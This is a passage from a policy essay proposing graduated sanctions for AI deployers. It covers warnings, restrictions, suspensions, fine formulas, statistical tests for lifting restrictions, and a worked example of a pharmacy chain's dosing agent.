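| Suspension of one use | Stop a use that restrictions can't make safe | Head of the regulator | A breach of a restriction, another repeat despite one, or a death that could easily recur | Same day |
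| Withdrawal of the system | End a danger that affects every use | Court or tribunal | Serious faults across several uses, or defiance of a suspension | After 30 days' notice, with the system suspended meanwhile |

The time limits are based on judgment rather than research. They are much shorter than Ofcom's, but California's DMV took only six days to ban Waymo from freeways.

Few regulators have all of these powers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests either a supervisory authority that can penalize companies or a license for releasing the most capable models. Licensing suits a handful of large developers, but requiring a license for every shop with a chatbot would be unreasonable. For deployers, a legislature would do better to give the regulator power over anyone who uses an AI system professionally.

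Restrictions and suspensions take effect before a hearing, so the deployer should get one within three weeks. An independent judge should hold it, not an employee of the agency that imposed the sanction.

The measures also work in different ways. Teodoro (2018) makes this point about Californian water utilities, which contacted wasteful households, then warned them, then fined them. The first contact gave people information, the warning raised the expected cost of carrying on, and the fine punished past waste. Information alone may be enough for a company that didn't know about a fault, but a company that has known for months doesn't need to be told again.

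The correction plan should be binding. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers some theoretical support. In its model, AI developers race for a large prize, and those that skip safety precautions move faster but risk a disaster. Punishing everyone who took risks sometimes made society worse off, because it slowed useful work. It worked better to punish only developers that had broken a promise to be safe.

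However, when a disaster happens in this model, the risk-taker loses only its own winnings and no one else is harmed. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, skipping them is best for society in the model until the chance of disaster reaches one in three. Developers in the model could also decline to promise anything. The model therefore supports punishing broken promises, but it doesn't justify letting a deployer avoid sanctions by refusing to make a plan.

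### Which incidents should start higher?

Most first incidents should lead to a warning, but some should start further up:

- If a serious fault could strike again tonight and the deployer has not contained it, the regulator should restrict the system immediately.
- If someone has died or an essential service has failed, the regulator should order a review and suspend the use involved, unless a narrower restriction clearly removes the danger.
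- If the deployer knowingly lied about an incident, the case should go straight to a fine and a review.
- If the deployer lacks the staff or skill to fix the fault, a restriction will do more good than a fine.

As with prompt reporting, the company's cooperation can reduce a fine in these cases but not a restriction.

### How large should a fine be?

A fine that is too small works like a price. Von Kaenel (2024) reports in *California lawmaker, water agencies reach deal on water-theft fines* that farmers in Northern California broke a drought order in 2022 because they knew the fines would be minimal.

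Fixed dollar amounts also lose value to inflation unless someone updates them. ACOEL, a body of environmental lawyers, reported that the federal cap on administrative fines for water pollution had risen with inflation from $125,000 to $287,632, while Iowa's had stayed at $10,000 for decades. From 2012 to 2021, the average federal penalty was almost seven times the average state penalty, though federal cases may also have been more serious.

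A fine of a given size usually deters a large deployer less than a small one, mainly because the large deployer gains more by leaving a fault in place. Taking a chatbot offline for repairs might lose a small shop $20,000 in profit and a large retailer $2 million. A $100,000 fine could deter the shop, but the retailer would come out ahead even if the regulator caught it every time. A rich company can also afford the fine more easily, but this matters less, because even a rich company would rather not pay $100,000 to save $10,000.

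Each of the usual formulas deals with part of this:

- **Fixed multiples**, like OSHA's, make the cost of a repeat predictable. But five times a trivial fine is still trivial for a large company.
- **A share of revenue** grows with the company, but revenue can be a poor guide to what the company gained. A supermarket has huge sales and thin margins, and its chatbot may matter little to either. An AI start-up might have millions of users and almost no revenue.
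- **Daily penalties** suit a missed deadline, because the company can stop them by acting. But if they end when the company announces a fix, it has a reason to announce one too early. They should end when it contains the fault, for example by turning off the feature, or when the regulator has tested the repair.

A combination would work better than any of them alone:

Fine = *G* + *m* × *B*

Here *G* is what the company gained or saved by breaking the law. *B* is a base amount, set by the seriousness of the violation and the yearly sales of the service that uses the AI system. The multiplier *m* is 1 for a first violation and 3 for a repeat, or 5 if the company hid the earlier incident. Suppose *B* is 1% of those sales, and both companies illegally leave a known fault in place:

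| | Small shop | Large retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from leaving the fault | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Yearly sales through the chatbot | $2 million | $500 million |
| Chance of being caught at which a flat $100,000 fine deters | Above 20% | None |
| Fine under the formula, first violation | $40,000 | $7 million |
| Chance of being caught at which it deters | Above 50% | Above 29% |
| Fine under the formula, repeat | $80,000 | $17 million |
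| Chance of being caught at which it deters | Above 25% | Above 12% |

The formula fines the shop less than the flat rate does, so it will deter a small deployer's first violation only if there is a good chance of detection. The regulator could raise *B* for serious harm. It would have to estimate *G*. Companies will dispute those estimates, but EPA already makes similar ones for polluters. Any cap should be a share of the whole corporate group's revenue, so that a company can't reduce its fines by putting a product in a small subsidiary.

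Fining a public hospital or a government agency makes less sense, because the money comes from patients or taxpayers. Restrictions, published findings and duties on named managers are better ways to put pressure on them.

### Why restrictions suit software

An AI deployer can often switch off one function in every copy of a system within minutes and switch it on again later, while leaving the rest running. O'Brien and colleagues list many possible restrictions, including blocking certain users, limiting the number of requests, filtering answers, removing tools such as web browsing and banning high-stakes uses.

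The restriction has to match the fault. If a chatbot reveals customers' addresses, the deployer can disconnect it from the customer database instead of halving its use, the way Cruise halved its fleet.

A restriction should also be technical wherever possible. Telling an agent not to log in to other companies' servers only adds another instruction it could ignore or misread. Taking away its passwords and blocking outside connections is much safer. The regulator should then test whether the block works, given that Anthropic's partner left an internet connection open by mistake.

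Some faults, such as a chatbot's flattery, are too general for this, although limiting conversation length might reduce the harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can't enforce most restrictions on models that anyone can download. A regulator can still restrict a deployer that runs such a model on its own computers, but would need to issue a separate order to each deployer.

### When people depend on the system

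Suspension becomes harder as more people rely on a system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been around long enough for much to depend on it. They warn that shutting down a widely used model could lead to deaths in some industries.

Even a short interruption can cause trouble. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly. A regulator that ordered an entire fleet to stop in place could cause the same problems.

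The regulator should compare the faulty system with whatever would replace it. Suppose doctors alone miss 6 collapsed lungs per 10,000 scans. With a diagnostic tool they miss 3, except on one brand of scanner, where they trust the tool's false negatives and miss 10. Suspending the tool everywhere would prevent 4 misses per 10,000 scans on that brand but cause 3 more per 10,000 on every other brand. Suspending it only on that brand would lead to the fewest misses.

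O'Brien and colleagues also suggest approving safety-critical customers in advance, so that they can keep their access when others lose it. In one of their invented scenarios, a company limits how many requests most users can make but exempts emergency services. In another, it shuts everyone out because attackers could break into the exempt accounts. Exemptions therefore help when the danger comes from other users, but not when an exempt customer, such as a hospital, has a system that is unsafe or that an attacker could take over.

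Hospitals and agencies should have to keep a fallback, such as staff who can do the work by hand, and practice using it. Otherwise, a deployer could get rid of its fallback, perhaps only to save money, and become practically impossible to suspend.

### Fixed steps or discretion?

A regulator that must follow fixed steps is predictable and can't quietly ignore its powers, as the US mine regulator did. But fixed steps treat deployers alike even if the repair would cost one far more than another.

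Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, estimated how much discretion helped California's water regulators. They found that differences in penalties for similar violations mostly reflected differences in the polluters' compliance costs, not the regulators' own preferences. Taking away discretion would have raised enforcement costs and led some polluters to comply less. In an earlier version, they found that a one-size-fits-all policy would increase violations by large polluters.

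Discretion helps with inspections too. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) used the Indian experiment with extra random inspections to estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Its choices were this effective even though it had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

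These regulators had years of experience with the same kinds of plants, experience that an AI regulator will lack. Limits on discretion also reduced American air pollution after 2014. A sensible compromise is to fix the minimum response and its deadline, but let the regulator choose the particular restriction or go further. A regulator that does less than the minimum should have to publish its reasons.

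Testing such rules in a simulation before imposing them on real companies would be useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that includes a regulator, though its purpose is to study AI benchmarks. Six invented AI companies compete for customers over 40 months. In some runs, language models make decisions for the companies, their funders and the regulator.

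The simulated regulator has its own ladder of measures: requests for voluntary commitments, public advisories, compulsory disclosures and audits, and sanctions. It responds more strongly as the incident rate passes 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. In the runs without language models, it must wait before reusing a measure, for instance three months for a voluntary commitment and ten months for a sanction. It can open an emergency investigation at any time.

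The simulation provides no evidence on whether this ladder works. When Dave and colleagues removed the regulator, the effects on one company's dominance of the market were small or inconsistent, and they drew no conclusion. All their reported runs used the same thresholds, so they did not compare a strict ladder with a lenient one. They also assumed that a sanction cuts a company's chance of an incident by a quarter, so a fall in incidents after a sanction would not be evidence that sanctions work. The language models running the companies were not told directly about the regulator's actions, so the threat of future sanctions could do little to deter them.

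The thresholds are modeling choices and would be poor rules for a real regulator. If a regulator counted incidents per month over ten months, one incident would pass the lowest threshold, two the middle one and three the highest, whatever the company's size. Each simulated company starts with a 20% chance of an incident per month, which is already above the middle threshold, before adjustments for its size, safety spending and record.

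### How much evidence should end a restriction?

Before a restriction ends, the deployer should show that its repair passes the regulator's tests, that the fault has become rarer in use, and that it has met its reporting duties. The regulator should set the pass mark when it imposes the restriction, and should decide whether to lift the restriction within 30 days of receiving the evidence. If the regulator misses that deadline, the deployer should be able to go to an independent judge.

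The required amount of use depends on how rare the fault was. Suppose a chatbot used to have one incident per million conversations. If the rate has not changed, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* conversations is:

P(0) = e<sup>−*n*/1,000,000</sup>

This falls to 5% when *n* is 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 million. So after 3 million conversations without an incident, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million, the deployer would need about 30 million conversations without an incident.

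A test that allows no incidents is also hard on deployers that have made a real improvement. The regulator could ask for more conversations and allow an incident or two:

| Most incidents allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the rate is unchanged | If it has halved | If it has fallen by 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 million | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5% | 31% | 92% |
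| 2 | 6.3 million | 5% | 39% | 97% |

Allowing an incident is reasonable for insults but not for break-ins, where even one more should keep the restriction in place.

The deployer must not keep restarting the test until it passes by chance. If it tried ten times without fixing anything, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. Its monitoring must also stay as good as it was. If the deployer now notices only half the share of its incidents that it used to, it needs 6 million clean conversations instead of 3 million.

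A deployer with 100 million conversations every six months would reach 3 million in less than six days, so the regulator should also set a minimum period. A deployer with 1 million would need 18 months. For small deployers, the regulator could rely more on tests that recreate the conditions of the original incident, because the fault should appear much more often in those tests than in ordinary use.

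By the same calculation, some existing requirements prove little. If a company's cars had no incidents in the minimum 25,000 test miles the California DMV requires for a permit change, the DMV could be 95% confident only that the incident rate was below about one per 8,300 miles. That much testing would reveal a frequent fault but could easily miss a rare one.

New model versions complicate the count because clean conversations with the old version may not apply to the new one. Dave and colleagues found that leading AI companies typically improve their best benchmark scores every 2.5 to 3.3 months, so a small deployer might go through several versions before it reached 3 million conversations. Forbidding updates could block security fixes, while restarting the count after every update would discourage improvements. A better rule would let the count continue if the new version does at least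 as well as the old one when the regulator recreates the original incidents, and restart it otherwise.

When a restriction ends, the deployer should restore the function to a small share of users first. The incident should stay on the deployer's record for the full three years.

### One deployer over 18 months

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to handle refills and to change doses when a doctor sends a new prescription. It receives 50,000 dose-change requests a month.

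| Month | What happens | What the regulator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent doubles two patients' doses, and one of them faints but recovers. The chain turns off dose changes that evening and reports within two days. | Sends a warning and requires a correction plan, with a fix due by the end of month 2. It imposes no restriction because the chain has contained the fault. |
| 2 | An executive certifies a fix and forecasts no more errors. | Allows dose changes to resume in month 3. |
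| 5 | The agent doubles another dose, but a pharmacist notices before the patient collects it. | Bans the agent from changing doses the same day, orders a review and publishes a finding. Refills continue. |
| 7 | The reviewer finds that the model mixes up prescriptions when the chain's software sends it two strengths of the same drug. | Puts the incidents on the records of both the chain and the model's provider. |
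| 8 | The chain changes its software to send one prescription at a time. | A separate panel fines the chain $1.3 million for inadequate human oversight. |
| 9 | The repaired agent passes the regulator's tests. | Lets the agent propose dose changes, but a pharmacist must approve each one. |
| 12 | The provider retires the old model, and the chain has to switch to a new one. | Decides whether the count of clean requests must start again. |
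| 15 | The agent has handled 300,000 requests without proposing a wrong dose. | Ends the approval requirement for 10% of requests, and for the rest over the next two months. |
| 18 | The chain has had no further errors. | Ends its closer scrutiny. |

The month 5 incident counted as a repeat, even though nobody got hurt, because it came after the chain had announced a fix and could easily have caused serious harm. It also exceeded the chain's forecast of zero incidents, which made the review mandatory. Suspending the whole agent would have delayed patients' ordinary refills, which had caused no problems.

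The reviewer also searched two years of records and found 12 wrong doses in 1.2 million requests, most of which pharmacists had quietly corrected. All 12 came before the first fix, so they did not count as repeats. The regulator did use them to set the earlier error rate at one per 100,000 requests, which is why the chain needed 300,000 requests without a wrong dose. The regulator counted the doses the agent proposed rather than those patients received, because the pharmacists' corrections would otherwise have hidden the fault.

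The chain saved $100,000 by not testing its first fix enough, and it sells $40 million of medicine a year through the agent, so the formula gives a base amount of $400,000 for the fine. The chain had reported the first incident, so the multiplier is 3 instead of 5.

Reasonable regulators would disagree about whether to restart the count at month 12, when the agent had handled 150,000 clean requests, half of what it needed. A cautious regulator would restart it, because the chain's first fix had also looked good at the time and the new model might have faults of its own. Pharmacists would then have to approve dose changes until month 18 instead of month 15.

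The regulator in this example let the count continue because the main repair was in the chain's software, which had not changed. In the regulator's recreated cases with two strengths of the same drug, the original setup had made errors in 2%, while the new model made none in 1,000, which put its error rate in those cases below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Pharmacists were still checking every dose, so misjudging the new model was unlikely to hurt anyone. If the agent had been changing doses without their approval, restarting the count would have been better.
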